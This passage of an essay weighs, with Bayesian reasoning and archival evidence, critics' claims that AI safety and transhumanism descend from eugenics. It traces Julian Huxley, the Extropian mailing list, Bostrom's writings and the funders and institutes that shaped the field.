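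The result also depends on how likely one thought influence was before seeing the evidence. Someone who started at 10% would end up at about 63% after seeing the acknowledgement, but at only 12.5% after learning about the mailing list. A critic and a defender of AI safety could accept every number in the table and still disagree about how likely influence was, though a good enough document would bring their estimates much closer together.

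### Why ten weak links may count as one

Hostile genealogies often rely on the number of connections. A mentions B in a talk, B spoke at C's conference, C gave money to D, and so on for several pages. Collier agrees that a claim that passes several straw-in-the-wind tests has important support, and the arithmetic also seems to support the critics. Ten links that each have a ratio of about 1.3, like the mailing list, would together raise a probability of 50% to 93%, which is nearly as strong as the evidence from the acknowledgement.

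But this multiplication is valid only if each link adds evidence beyond what the others provide. Suppose the philosopher and the older writer were on the same list. Because of the list, they also went to the same annual meeting, knew the same moderator, used the same slang and appeared in each other's address books. All this would probably have happened whether or not one of them influenced the other. Once we know about the list, the other nine links therefore have ratios close to 1, and the total stays at about 56%.

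In practice the later links might add a little. If each of the nine had a ratio of 1.05, the combined ratio for all ten would be about 2, which gives 67%, still far below 93%. A reader who counts connections without asking how they arose won't notice the difference.

Several reports of a link can also share one source. If ten articles report that a certain founder admired a certain eugenicist, and all ten rely on the same interview, they provide only one piece of evidence. A reader can check for this by tracing each citation back to a document or a witness.

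Selection is another problem. Anyone who searches a large and talkative community for links to a disreputable ancestor will find several, whether or not the ancestor mattered, much like Butterfield's historian with his quotations from Luther. To judge these links as evidence, a reader needs to know where the historian looked and what else the same search turned up.

### A lineage traced by stated search rules

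*The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) comes much closer to supplying this information. It is useful here for its method. Its findings can't show where AI safety came from, because it covers a different field, research on whether artificial entities deserve rights or other moral consideration. Harris wrote it for the Sentience Institute and openly wants the field to grow, so it is a friendly history with a purpose.

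Harris began with publications that an earlier review had found through a systematic keyword search. Harris then checked the reference lists of the important ones and the later works that cited them, reading titles and sometimes abstracts to decide what to pursue. Finally, Harris searched the full texts of 270 of the review's 294 items for names and terms that might reveal an influence, excluding each author's own works from the count for that author's name, and published the results in a spreadsheet.

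The word "transhumanism" appeared in 15 of the 270 texts (5.6%) and "effective altruism" in 7 (2.6%). Names associated with those movements appeared more often, with Bostrom in 71 texts and Yudkowsky in 35. A historian who cited only Bostrom's count to give AI rights a transhumanist ancestry would leave out the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who also appeared in 71 texts, as well as "environmental ethics", which appeared in 49, and "animals", which appeared in 216. Harris published the whole list, so readers can see which other candidate ancestors pass the same test.

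The counts are rough. Harris did not check the matches by hand, so a search for the animal ethicist Peter Singer's surname may have counted other people named Singer. A mention also doesn't show what an author took from the person mentioned. The lawyer Robert Freitas wrote an early article on robot rights in 1985 and later worked mainly on nanotechnology. Bostrom cited Freitas several times and thanked him in a 2003 paper, so the two would look strongly linked in any diagram of influence. But Harris found that the citations concerned tiny robots and space exploration, and that none was to the article on robot rights.

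After reading the citations, Harris concluded that the transhumanists had little direct influence on academic discussion of AI rights for some years. The exceptions include a 1992 essay on legal personhood for AI, in which the law professor Lawrence Solum cited the roboticist Hans Moravec and an early work by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Many later scholars took up Solum's essay. Harris also acknowledged that similar discussions might have arisen without the transhumanists, because one author had discussed the moral standing of simulated beings before Bostrom's work on the subject, and another seems to have done so independently of it.

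Harris considered coincidence a real possibility in other cases too. The American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots, which started in 1999, used the same language of "robots" and "rights" as several earlier academic articles. Its website named almost no intellectual influences, so Harris wrote that the overlap could be entirely coincidental, or that both could have picked up the language from science fiction. Brian Tomasik, a researcher who writes about the suffering of artificial minds, coined the phrase "suffering subroutines" in 2011, and Meghan Winsby used it in the title of a paper in 2013. Although the phrase is unusual enough to suggest influence, Tomasik himself wondered whether the match was a coincidence and thought Winsby might have meant something slightly different by it.

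The method has weaknesses that a similar study of AI safety would need to avoid. Harris had no strict rules for which works to include, so another researcher might have told a somewhat different story from the same material. Harris was also more likely to discuss works that seemed to have arisen independently, which must partly explain the study's main finding, that researchers in the field often seemed unaware of one another. People don't cite everything they read, particularly in magazines and on websites, so a missing citation is only modest evidence against influence.

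One of Harris's footnotes shows how much careful searching can establish. Bostrom is well known for arguing, in 2003, that we may be living in a computer simulation. Moravec had hinted at the idea in a 1988 book and discussed it explicitly in an interview published in 1995. Bostrom's paper cites that book, but for something else, and he didn't mention Moravec when an interviewer later asked how he had come up with the argument. The dates fit and Bostrom knew the book, so the claim that he got the idea from Moravec passes two hoop tests, but Harris reports these facts without making that claim.

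## Evidence from texts: Julian Huxley and the later transhumanists

The critics' claim 2, that the TESCREAL movements descend from eugenics, depends heavily on Julian Huxley, because he was both a leading eugenicist and an early user of the word "transhumanism". If Max More and the other Extropians got their ideas from him, the critics have a documented link to fill the widest gap in their account; otherwise they need another link between Galton and the Extropians.

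### What Huxley wanted in 1957

*Transhumanism* (Huxley 1957), an essay of about five pages that the journal *Ethics in Progress* reprinted in 2015, begins with the observation that evolution has produced a species able to understand it. Huxley wrote that it was as if someone had made humanity the "managing director" of evolution without asking whether it wanted the job.

The job, for Huxley, was to realise human possibilities as fully as possible, and most of the means he listed were in keeping with progressive education. He wanted better teaching, music and mathematics for ordinary children, towns that weren't ugly, and techniques for reaching spiritual peace that people could learn as they learn tennis. He didn't mention genes or intelligent machines here, or use the word "eugenics".

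In a less innocent passage, Huxley wrote that the aim should be "quality of people, not mere quantity", and that this required a concerted policy against population growth. Eugenicists often talked about the "quality" of a population, and Huxley had been vice-president of the Eugenics Society from 1937 to 1944. A reader who knew this could reasonably suspect that he meant more than family planning.

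His other writings clearly show that he supported eugenics. In 1946, as the first head of UNESCO, he wrote that a radical eugenic policy would be politically impossible for many years, but that UNESCO should inform the public so that people might come to consider it. According to the online magazine Seen & Unseen, he told a symposium in 1962 that civilisation was "becoming dysgenic", meaning that human heredity was getting worse, and called for new techniques of reproduction. One technique he favoured was artificial insemination with sperm from donors whom couples would choose for their qualities.

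That sounds like liberal eugenics, but Huxley was less liberal about the poor. In *Eugenics in Evolutionary Perspective*, his 1962 lecture to the Eugenics Society, he described a "social problem group" in the big cities whose members he believed were genetically below average. He recommended voluntary sterilisation and better contraception for them, and saw no reason to rule out the kind of compulsion governments used against infectious disease.

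Huxley's views on race changed. In 1924 he wrote crudely racist articles about Black Americans for the *Spectator*. But in *We Europeans* (1935), he and the anthropologist A. C. Haddon attacked Nazi race theory and proposed that scientists replace the word "race" with "ethnic group" when describing human groups. By the 1950s his eugenics concerned class and intelligence much more than race. These changes complicate the argument of critics who trace racism in today's AI companies to the eugenic roots of transhumanism.

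The link from eugenics to Huxley himself is strong. He held eugenic and transhumanist views at the same time, and both followed from his belief that humans should direct their own evolution. The link from eugenics to his 1957 essay is only moderate, because a government could carry out nearly everything in it without any eugenics. Some retellings overstate the connection. Globaïa, summarizing Gebru and Torres's paper, says Huxley developed transhumanism while he was president of the Eugenics Society. He became president in 1959, but he had already used the word "transhumanism" in a 1951 lecture.

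### Where the Extropians got the word

More published an essay called "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy" in 1990. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, he writes that Huxley's usage "came to light years after the term was independently coined". He has an obvious interest in this account, since it makes him the one who coined the term. But after an Indian newspaper published a timeline of transhumanism, More (2013) wrote to the Extropian list, in an email headed *DNA India*, that his co-editor, not he, had coined "extropy". That makes his claim about "transhumanism" a little easier to believe.

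The history of the word "transhumanism" also makes this claim easier to believe. The Oxford English Dictionary dates the word from 1957, as the lexicographer Jesse Sheidlower noted in *transhumanism* (2026), an email to other students of language, but there are older examples. Peter Harrison and Joseph Wolyniak traced Huxley's first use to the 1951 lecture and suggested that he might have found the word in the work of W. D. Lighthall, a Canadian essayist who wrote in 1940 about the "transhumanism" of Saint Paul.

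Dard and Moatti (2016), in *Aux origines du mot 'transhumanisme'*, report this study and add an earlier French case. In May 1939 the engineer Jean Coutrot gave a talk on transhumanism at a conference he had organised. He used the word in at least three senses, one of them close to Huxley's idea of a humanity that keeps evolving. Coutrot was a friend of Huxley's brother Aldous, so the word may have passed between them in either direction, and Dard and Moatti doubt that anyone will be able to determine which. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin wrote in 1949 about people's chance to "trans-humanise" themselves.

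By 1990 the word "transhumanism" was even easier to invent, because "transhuman" was already in circulation and needed only the suffix "-ism". The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* lists a 1953 story called "The Trans-Human". Robert Ettinger, who launched the idea of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, used "transhuman" in *Man into Superman* (1972). The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who later called himself FM-2030, used it in a book chapter the same year. He published *Are You a Transhuman?* in 1989, a year before More's essay. According to More, FM-2030 never called his ideas "transhumanism".

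Huxley used the word "transhumanism" before More did, so More could have taken it from him. But the claim that he did does badly on Quentin Skinner's second condition for influence, that the later writer could not have found it elsewhere.

A post to the Extropian email list also suggests that the Extropians did not consciously name their philosophy after Huxley's. In April 1998, ten years after the first issue of More's magazine *Extropy*, a subscriber named Thom Quinn asked whether anyone on the list was familiar with Huxley's writing. In *The first transhumanist* (Quinn 1998), he suggested that Huxley deserved that title, but he gave Huxley's word as "transhumance", which is the seasonal movement of livestock between pastures. If the Extropians had named their philosophy after Huxley's, a subscriber would hardly have needed to introduce them to him.

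Some people on the list did know of Huxley, though. The Australian science fiction writer Damien Broderick, whom Quinn quoted in a reply (1998), already thought of him as an extremely important evolutionary thinker whose writing on culture people had neglected. The next day, in *Julian Huxley, Religion, Kleenex*, Broderick (1998) posted an article he had written in 1967, in which he now saw "curious intimations of transhumanism". The Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* lists Broderick among the early users of "transhuman". So Huxley may have influenced the Extropians indirectly, through science fiction writers who had read him in the 1960s.

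Establishing that route would require evidence that More, Ettinger or FM-2030 encountered Huxley in their reading before 1990. An old reading list or a letter would be enough. Without such evidence, the claim that the later transhumanists took the word directly from Huxley is weak and probably false, and an indirect link remains an open question.

### Whether the programme came without the word

The Extropians could have taken Huxley's programme without knowing what he had called it. Huxley and More both thought that humans were a stage in evolution and should deliberately take themselves further.

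The difference between Huxley and More is smaller than it seems. More's defenders often point out that Huxley wanted "man remaining man", while More's 1990 definition looked forward to intelligent life "beyond its currently human form". But Huxley also expected a new kind of existence, as different from ours as ours is from Peking man's.

They differed more over politics. Huxley wanted governments to plan. The first issue of *Extropy* in 1988 included libertarian politics among its topics, and in 1991 the magazine published an essay on the "anarcho-capitalist" idea of privately produced law, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The Extropians might have accepted Huxley's aim and rejected his methods. But they could have found the same aim in many places, because people had discussed directing human evolution since soon after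 Darwin.

A critic trying to trace transhumanism to the biology of the eugenic era would probably do better to start with the biologist J. B. S. Haldane than with Huxley. In *Daedalus* (1924), Haldane imagined a society that used genetics to make people taller, healthier and cleverer, and grew babies outside the womb. The physicist J. D. Bernal followed in 1929 with a book about space colonies and bionic implants. Nick Bostrom, who has written a history of the movement, describes Ettinger as continuing the tradition that Haldane and Bernal started, and the Extropians certainly knew Ettinger's work. Max More says only that the earlier writers "may have had an indirect influence". As with Huxley, the critic would need documents to support each link.

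### Bostrom's history and the adopted ancestor

*A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom 2005) contains two kinds of history. Its account of the mailing lists and organisations of the 1990s covers people Bostrom knew and events he took part in. The earlier sections start with Gilgamesh, who looked for a herb that would make him immortal, and continue through the alchemists and Francis Bacon to Benjamin Franklin, who wished he could be preserved in a cask of Madeira and revived in a later century. Bostrom includes Gilgamesh because he wanted something transhumanists also want, not because anyone thinks he influenced the founding of the Extropy Institute.

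Huxley belongs with the adopted ancestors. In February 1999 Bostrom was finishing the FAQ for the World Transhumanist Association, which he had founded with the philosopher David Pearce. Natasha Vita-More, an artist who was married to More, objected to the draft in *Re: The FAQ is completed!* (Vita-More 1999) because it didn't credit More with defining transhumanism. Bostrom conceded the point in his reply under the same heading (1999). He now thought that Huxley had introduced the term for "a different (though related) concept", that Ettinger and FM-2030 had defined "transhuman" much as people still used it, and that More had then defined "transhumanism" in its modern sense. Bostrom was being diplomatic, but both he and Vita-More discussed Huxley as part of the question of who had used a word first, and neither claimed to have learned anything from him.

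In his 2005 history, Bostrom also misattributes Huxley's paragraph about transcending ourselves to *Religion Without Revelation* (1927). Dard and Moatti point out that he took this date from another author, and that the word "transhumanism" appears only in a revised edition of that book from 1957. In the 2011 reprint, Bostrom corrected the source to *New Bottles for New Wine*, the 1957 book in which Huxley's essay first appeared. Someone who had formed his views by reading Huxley would be unlikely to put the key passage in the wrong book and date it thirty years too early. Together with the emails, this is fairly strong evidence that Huxley was adopted retrospectively.

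Bostrom also seems to have cared which thinkers transhumanism was associated with. He plays down the link to Friedrich Nietzsche, who wrote that man was something to overcome, and suggests that transhumanism has as much or more in common with the liberal philosopher John Stuart Mill. That may be so, but it concerns resemblance rather than influence. More, who was there at the start, writes that Nietzsche's language did inspire some transhumanists.

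Huxley gets similar treatment. In the 2011 version Bostrom condemns the eugenics programmes of the early twentieth century and says that the authorities forcibly sterilised about 64,000 Americans. Soon afterwards he introduces Huxley as a distinguished biologist, the first head of UNESCO and a founder of the World Wildlife Fund. He doesn't mention that Huxley was president of the Eugenics Society.

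Critics then supplied the missing fact. The ancestors they name already appear in lists like Bostrom's and More's, so the critics may well have started from those. Bostrom and More both discuss Huxley and Bacon, and More also includes the Russian Cosmist Nikolai Fedorov. Torres, a former transhumanist, would have had every chance to read such histories. This evidence is only suggestive, since other books contain the same names.

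The critics could have found someone worse than Huxley, which counts against the suspicion that they picked him for his bad reputation. In August 1939 Coutrot sent his "transhumanist" good wishes to the surgeon Alexis Carrel, who had proposed in a best-selling book that some criminals be killed with gas. A critic who wanted only to disgrace the word would have emphasized that letter.

But the list the critics inherited has a problem. Transhumanists adopted Huxley as an ancestor in the late 1990s, so he cannot have made them transhumanists in the 1980s. Both supporters and opponents of the movement now overstate his role. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, in *Julian Huxley*, counts him among the intellectual founders of its tradition, and Seen & Unseen calls him the movement's "intellectual father". Humanity+, the largest transhumanist organisation, described him in its *Report on the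 Meaning of Transhuman* as a Catholic priest, possibly by confusing him with Teilhard. Transhumanists who claim Huxley as an ancestor should expect questions about him, but their answers won't show that he founded the movement.

### Eugenics by definition

Torres's other argument, that transhumanism is liberal eugenics by definition, doesn't depend on Huxley. It relies on a definition of eugenics broad enough to include parents' free choices. Some philosophers accept the name, including Nicholas Agar, who defended the practice in his 2004 book *Liberal Eugenics*.

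Critics were making this argument long before the term TESCREAL was coined. In *Advocates for transhuman*, a web page from 2002 or later, the Center for Genetics and Society directed readers to a section called "Promoting the New Eugenics" for more about a 1998 conference on altering human embryos. The word "new" describes what people were proposing but doesn't show where they got the idea. Truthdig likewise ran Torres's 2023 article in a series subtitled "New Names, Old Ideas", but an idea can be old without having been passed down through a particular line of people.

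The argument works on its own terms. Bostrom's history includes the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select, of the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. Savulescu allows others to persuade the parents but not to force them. Suppose a couple has two embryos that are identical except that one has a gene predisposing it to asthma. Savulescu would tell them to choose the other, which is eugenics under the broad definition.

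The definition also covers every clinic that screens embryos for a fatal childhood disease, so calling something eugenics is not enough to show that it is wrong. The critic has to explain what liberal eugenics shares with the cruelties of the old kind. Some have made serious attempts to do this. Some disability activists, for example, argue that selecting against a disability expresses contempt for people who have it, and the strength of that argument does not depend on anything about Huxley.

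The definition also does not cover AI safety. Keeping an AI system under control does not involve human heredity, so the argument would apply only to safety researchers who also hold transhumanist views.

### Bostrom's email and the fertility passage

For claim 3, that eugenic attitudes persist, critics rely on the two texts by Bostrom that Torres cites. Bostrom later did much to make the risk from superintelligence a respectable subject. One of the texts is an email he sent in 1996, when he was in his early twenties, during a discussion about offensive ways of saying things. In it he gave a sentence about Black people's intelligence as an example of the blunt statements he liked, and added that he thought it was true. He then warned that most people would take the sentence as an expression of racial hatred, and used a slur to show what they would hear.

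In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology that called the email disgusting and said it did not represent his views, then or now. He attributed some differences in cognitive ability to unequal education, nutrition and health care. He said that whether genes also contributed to differences between groups wasn't his area, and left the question to others. Torres's complaint that Bostrom never withdrew the claim is partly fair, because Bostrom disowned the whole email but didn't say the claim was false.

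The email is strong evidence about Bostrom in 1996. The "then" in his apology is hard to believe, since he wrote plainly at the time that he thought the sentence was true. The email is much weaker evidence about the list, which attracted thousands of subscribers over the years. To learn about them, we would want to know how others replied and how often such messages appeared. The email is weaker evidence still about people who work on AI safety today, many of whom were small children in 1996 or not yet born.

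The email is almost no evidence of descent from eugenics through Huxley, who had been telling people since 1935 to stop talking about race. Two years before the email, Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray had published *The Bell Curve*, a best-seller about intelligence that discussed differences between racial groups at length. Anyone interested in IQ in 1996 could have picked up the idea from the argument over that book.

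The second text is more interesting for claim 2. In *Existential Risks* (2002), which helped found the study of threats to humanity's survival, Bostrom included a short section on "dysgenic" pressures. If less intellectually talented people kept having more children for long enough, he wrote, humans might evolve into a less brainy but more fertile species, "homo philoprogenitus". He then gave reasons not to worry. IQ scores had been rising, and natural selection was so slow that other developments, such as genetic engineering, would make the problem irrelevant first.

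Huxley had used the same word for the same fear forty years earlier, but drew the opposite conclusion, that people had to act. "Dysgenic" is a eugenicist's term, and few people would arrive at it without some contact with eugenic writing. So something from the older movement did reach a founding text of the newer one. It may not have come from Huxley, because other authors were still writing about dysgenic trends in the 1990s.

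The invented species name may be a better clue. The physicist Charles Galton Darwin, Huxley's immediate predecessor as president of the Eugenics Society, predicted that people who used contraception would give way to a variety he called "Homo progenitivus". The ecologist Garrett Hardin quoted this prediction in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), which generations of students have read. Bostrom may have half remembered the phrase. He may equally have made up his own, since "philoprogenitive" means "fond of having children" and the joke is fairly obvious to anyone who knows the word.

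This is the best textual link between eugenics and the thinking behind AI safety. I would grade it as moderate for the worry about fertility, but it doesn't extend to the rest of the article. Bostrom also discussed the danger of a badly programmed superintelligence in the same article, and deleting the section on fertility would leave that argument unchanged.

### A definition of intelligence

Critics have also pointed to a citation in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft on their early experiments with the language model GPT-4. The paper uses a definition of intelligence from an editorial that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson published in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994 with the signatures of 51 other researchers. The editorial defined intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning,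 solving problems and learning from experience.

The editorial has a bad pedigree. Gottfredson wrote it during the quarrel over *The Bell Curve*, and in it she gave average IQs for racial groups and suggested that genes might contribute to the differences. Her research had received money from the Pioneer Fund, which American eugenicists started in 1937.

Bubeck and colleagues cited the editorial and used its definition as a guide, but they borrowed only that one sentence. It mentions neither race nor heredity, and it had already appeared in other AI papers. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for example, included it in a 2007 collection of definitions, before Legg helped to found DeepMind. Bubeck and colleagues also discussed Legg and Hutter's own definition, which concerns an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments, and could have organised much the same experiments around it.

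A critic can fairly ask why nobody checked what else was in the editorial, or whether someone did and thought it didn't matter. Either careless citation or sympathy with Gottfredson's views on race would explain the footnote, so on its own it is only weak evidence of eugenic attitudes. It is even weaker evidence about the people trying to make such systems safe, because the paper is about what GPT-4 could do.

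## Evidence from people, institutions and money

The critics have much stronger evidence once their story moves from Huxley to the 1990s. The Extropians left an archive of their emails, and several of them went on to found institutes, raise money and hire people. Torres told the journalist Justin Hendrix, in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), that AI safety "emerged directly" out of the TESCREAL movement, and that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI did too. That statement covers claim 1, that the seven movements form one cluster, and the institutional half of claim 4.

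Nearly all the people involved knew one another, but that alone does not prove Torres right. A connection between two people can be an idea, a payment, a job or a conversation at a party, and some of these change an institution much more than others.

### From the mailing list to the first institutes

According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), an article about an online debate that reunited them, More, Vita-More, Yudkowsky and the researcher Anders Sandberg were very active on the Extropian list in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Bostrom was posting there by 1996. Torres also counts the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an active participant. But Kurzweil published a book about the coming of intelligent machines in 1990, before the list started, so he can't have got the idea there. His link to the Extropians was mainly that he knew them.

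Yudkowsky joined the list in his teens. He has credited the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge with giving him the idea of the singularity, so the list probably gave him an audience and people to argue with more than it gave him the belief itself. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with money from the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins.

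The institute first aimed to build a superintelligence soon. Yudkowsky assumed at the time that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out the right thing to do. Within a few years he decided that he had been badly wrong, and the institute turned to making such a machine safe. He kept the hope from his Extropian years that AI would transform everything, but he came to fear AI by rejecting part of what he had believed then. Those years still influenced the institute's safety work, but that work did not simply continue an Extropian programme.

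Bostrom worked on the same subject at Oxford, where he founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. His *Superintelligence* (2014) cites Yudkowsky repeatedly, so ideas clearly passed between the two men.

Histories by people inside the field can leave out this period entirely. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which arranges 323 events into a timeline, begins in 2005 with Bostrom's institute and puts the founding of MIRI in the same year, five years too late. This start date selects the field's ancestors as effectively as a hostile historian can, because the account of the field's birth then begins with a philosophical question at Oxford and omits the Extropians.

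The Future of Humanity Institute later shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a link Torres often mentions, but this shows only that their staff met. The careers of people who worked at the institute are better evidence of a connection. Toby Ord, a founder of effective altruism, had a post there and, before the movement existed, wrote an article with Bostrom defending human enhancement. Nick Beckstead, an early longtermist philosopher who also worked at the institute, was later able to fund work based on longtermist ideas. He became a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that was for years the safety field's largest donor, and then ran the FTX Future Fund, which gave away Sam Bankman-Fried's money.

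### How the donors came to believe it

The most useful witnesses to influence are people who started out unconvinced, such as Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy. In 2012 he published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong, arguing that donors should not support it. In 2016 he published an essay about three subjects on which he had changed his mind, including the risks of advanced AI and the value of the effective altruism community.

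Karnofsky had rejected the institute's case in public, so he can't simply have brought the belief with him. He then discussed it for years with people who held it. Other things also changed between 2012 and 2016, including AI, which improved a great deal. Even so, this is strong evidence that the community influenced the field's main funder.

Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, is a second case. He has said that reading Yudkowsky in 2009 persuaded him to take the risk seriously. He had no earlier record of spending money on it, and afterwards he helped found and fund both the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in the United States.

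*A genealogy of AI safety* treats the Future of Life Institute's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico as the moment when the field gained its first big donor, Open Philanthropy. The foundation's spending on technical safety rose from $1.19 million that year to $43.2 million in 2017 and $81.7 million in 2021. The 2017 figure is a little misleading because $30 million of it was a single grant to OpenAI.

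Money did not always decide what researchers worked on, so a critic can't assume that their interests followed the donors'. Interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a neural network, received only about $1 million in the grants that the timeline itemises, yet it became one of the busiest parts of the field. Those grants understate its total funding, because companies pay for much of the work themselves.

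### From the Singularity Summit to the laboratories

The Singularity Institute made Ben Goertzel its director of research in the late 2000s, but he did not adopt its beliefs about AI risk. In 2010 he published an essay rejecting what he called the institute's "scary idea", that an AGI would almost certainly destroy humanity unless its makers had first found a way to guarantee that it was friendly. A network diagram would show a strong tie between Goertzel and Yudkowsky, although they disagreed about the central question of AI safety.

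Goertzel got the term "artificial general intelligence" from Shane Legg, who had worked at his AI company around 2000. Legg suggested it when Goertzel needed a title for a book about machines with broad abilities, and Goertzel popularised it. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in 1997, apparently without either of them knowing.

Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, in 2006. Legg and Demis Hassabis used the 2010 meeting to reach Thiel. Yudkowsky introduced them, and Thiel's fund became one of DeepMind's first investors. Few investors in 2010 would have listened to a plan to build AGI, though Legg and Hassabis might have found the money elsewhere. This is good evidence of influence on the race to build AGI, but much weaker evidence of influence on the safety field, which already existed.

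OpenAI's founders had also been reading writers who worried about AI. In February 2023 Sam Altman, its chief executive, posted that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Torres relies on this post, but Altman wrote it more than seven years after the founding, and he was probably teasing Yudkowsky, who considers the AI race a catastrophe. Statements from before OpenAI existed are more convincing, because they can't have been made to invent an ancestry for the company. In February 2015, ten months before the launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's book. Musk, another founder, had recommended it on Twitter the summer before.

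Anthropic's early funders came from the same circles. According to the company's announcements, Tallinn led its first investment round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, also took part. Bankman-Fried led the next round, which raised $580 million in April 2022. The founders had left OpenAI and settled on their plan before these investors funded it, so the investors made the plan possible but didn't originate it. Google and Amazon later invested far more, and nobody attributes their interest to Extropianism.

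### What Ahmed and colleagues found

Most of this evidence concerns perhaps two dozen prominent people. For everyone else, the main study is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, and four colleagues. It appeared in the same special issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's paper. Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community develops and sustains itself, rather than its ancestry.

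"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" examines four parts of the field: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It concludes that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. In this community, recruitment and research support each other. For example, a student might join a reading group, get career advice from a related organisation, take a job at a technology company and read papers on a forum in the evening. Because members spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas reach well beyond the forums.

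In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that many of the recruits had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied physics or philosophy. She said they tended to read the same few books, including *Superintelligence*, Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. The community was not very big when the research began in 2022, she said, but it had a lot of money, and its members built on one another's forum posts quickly and without peer review.

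*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed code of research conduct, cites the study to warn that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that its members may all come to think alike. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* supports the general picture, reporting that alignment research grew out of Yudkowsky's work and that many prominent researchers call his writings formative. Researchers with respectable academic careers gain little outside the community by crediting a self-taught blogger, so they are more believable on this point than Bismarck was about Frederick the Great.

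This evidence supports the institutional half of claim 4. The safety field had a recognisable core, and effective altruists and longtermists did much to build it.

### What the overlap leaves open

The study establishes that there was a channel through which books, jobs and money reached new people. It was not designed to find out whether eugenic aims also spread through it.

Many people in the field have read *Superintelligence*, which Ahmed told Overthink contains "eugenicist" thought experiments. Bostrom does discuss selecting embryos for intelligence, as one of several routes to minds cleverer than ours. Most of what the field went on to produce, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, owes nothing to those pages. However, Yudkowsky and some others on LessWrong have taken up the idea of making people more intelligent, possibly by genetic means, so that someone will be clever enough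 to solve the alignment problem. On the broad definition, the genetic version of this is liberal eugenics. But they mostly defend it as a response to the danger from AI, whereas the critics' account requires eugenic ideas to have led to the concern about AI.

Membership is a poor guide to belief. Ahmed told Hendrix that she used to meet people in effective altruism merchandise who would say, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." Some computer science professors took FTX money to get out of a semester's teaching and thought of it as just another grant. Torres spent ten years in the movement, working mostly on AI safety, so a diagram that assigned beliefs to people by their connections would wrongly count Torres as a TESCREAList.

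### Where the search begins

The FTX grants also raise a sampling problem. To see who did AI safety work, Ahmed and her colleagues started with the FTX Future Fund. Longtermists ran that fund and gave money to people whose work they thought important. Anyone who starts from its grants will find many connections between AI safety and longtermism. A researcher who had started with university laboratories that study software reliability might have found far fewer.

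This problem is more serious for Gebru and Torres, because they start from well-known people who already link several of the movements. Almost any search that starts this way will find connections. Someone who knows 150 people, each of whom knows 150 others, can be two introductions away from as many as 22,500 people, and the Extropian mailing list was large. In the San Francisco Bay Area, programmers with such a link may outnumber those without one.

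Evidence from personal links needs a comparison group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a historian checks 40 founders of AI safety organisations and finds that 30 are within two introductions of an Extropian. The historian then checks 40 founders of ordinary software companies from the same cities and years. If 28 of them have the same kind of link, the likelihood ratio is about 1.07, and the original finding is almost no evidence for the critics' claim. If only 6 do, the ratio is 5, and the finding does support the critics.

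Nobody seems to have made this comparison. Ahmed and colleagues say they don't explore parallel communities in depth. They didn't need to for their purpose, but it means their study can't show that the safety community is unusually close-knit. Silva does compare safety research with ethics research, but only by the content of papers. Silva also cites work on co-authorship that finds the two fields separated from each other, but that separation is true of ethics research as much as of safety research.

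It would also help to start with the Extropian list and trace what its members did later. Most subscribers presumably founded nothing, but Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai all worked on Bitcoin or its forerunners, and the economist Robin Hanson promoted prediction markets. A historian of digital money could trace its origins to the same list equally well.

A historian who counts only declared links to effective altruism will miss some, which biases the count against the critics. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts in which people suggested not mentioning a project's connection to the movement, or playing it down. This is a reason to look harder for documents in both groups, but it doesn't justify assuming what they would contain.

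### The missing cosmists

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has complained that he has never met a cosmist. If someone in his position can't find a member of one of the seven movements in the TESCREAL bundle, the bundle looks made up. Torres answers that it describes historical connections between the movements, not their current membership.

Torres's answer is fair as a point about history. Nobody sits in the British Parliament as a Whig today, but the Liberal Democrats descend from the Whigs through the old Liberal Party, so a history of the party should include them. Similarly, hardly anyone calls themselves an Extropian now, but the Extropians plainly matter to this history.

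Cosmism is a weak part of the genealogy even as history, though. Goertzel published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010, ten years after Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute and five years after Bostrom founded his own institute, so modern cosmism under that name can't have inspired either of them. It is easy to leave cosmism out of the story of the AGI race, although Torres has challenged sceptics such as Seth Lazar to tell that story without all seven ideologies and says it can't be done. Goertzel has to appear because he employed Legg and popularised the term AGI, but he had done both before he wrote the manifesto. The older Russian Cosmists are early enough, but the critics need evidence that someone in the chain had read them, as they already do with Huxley.

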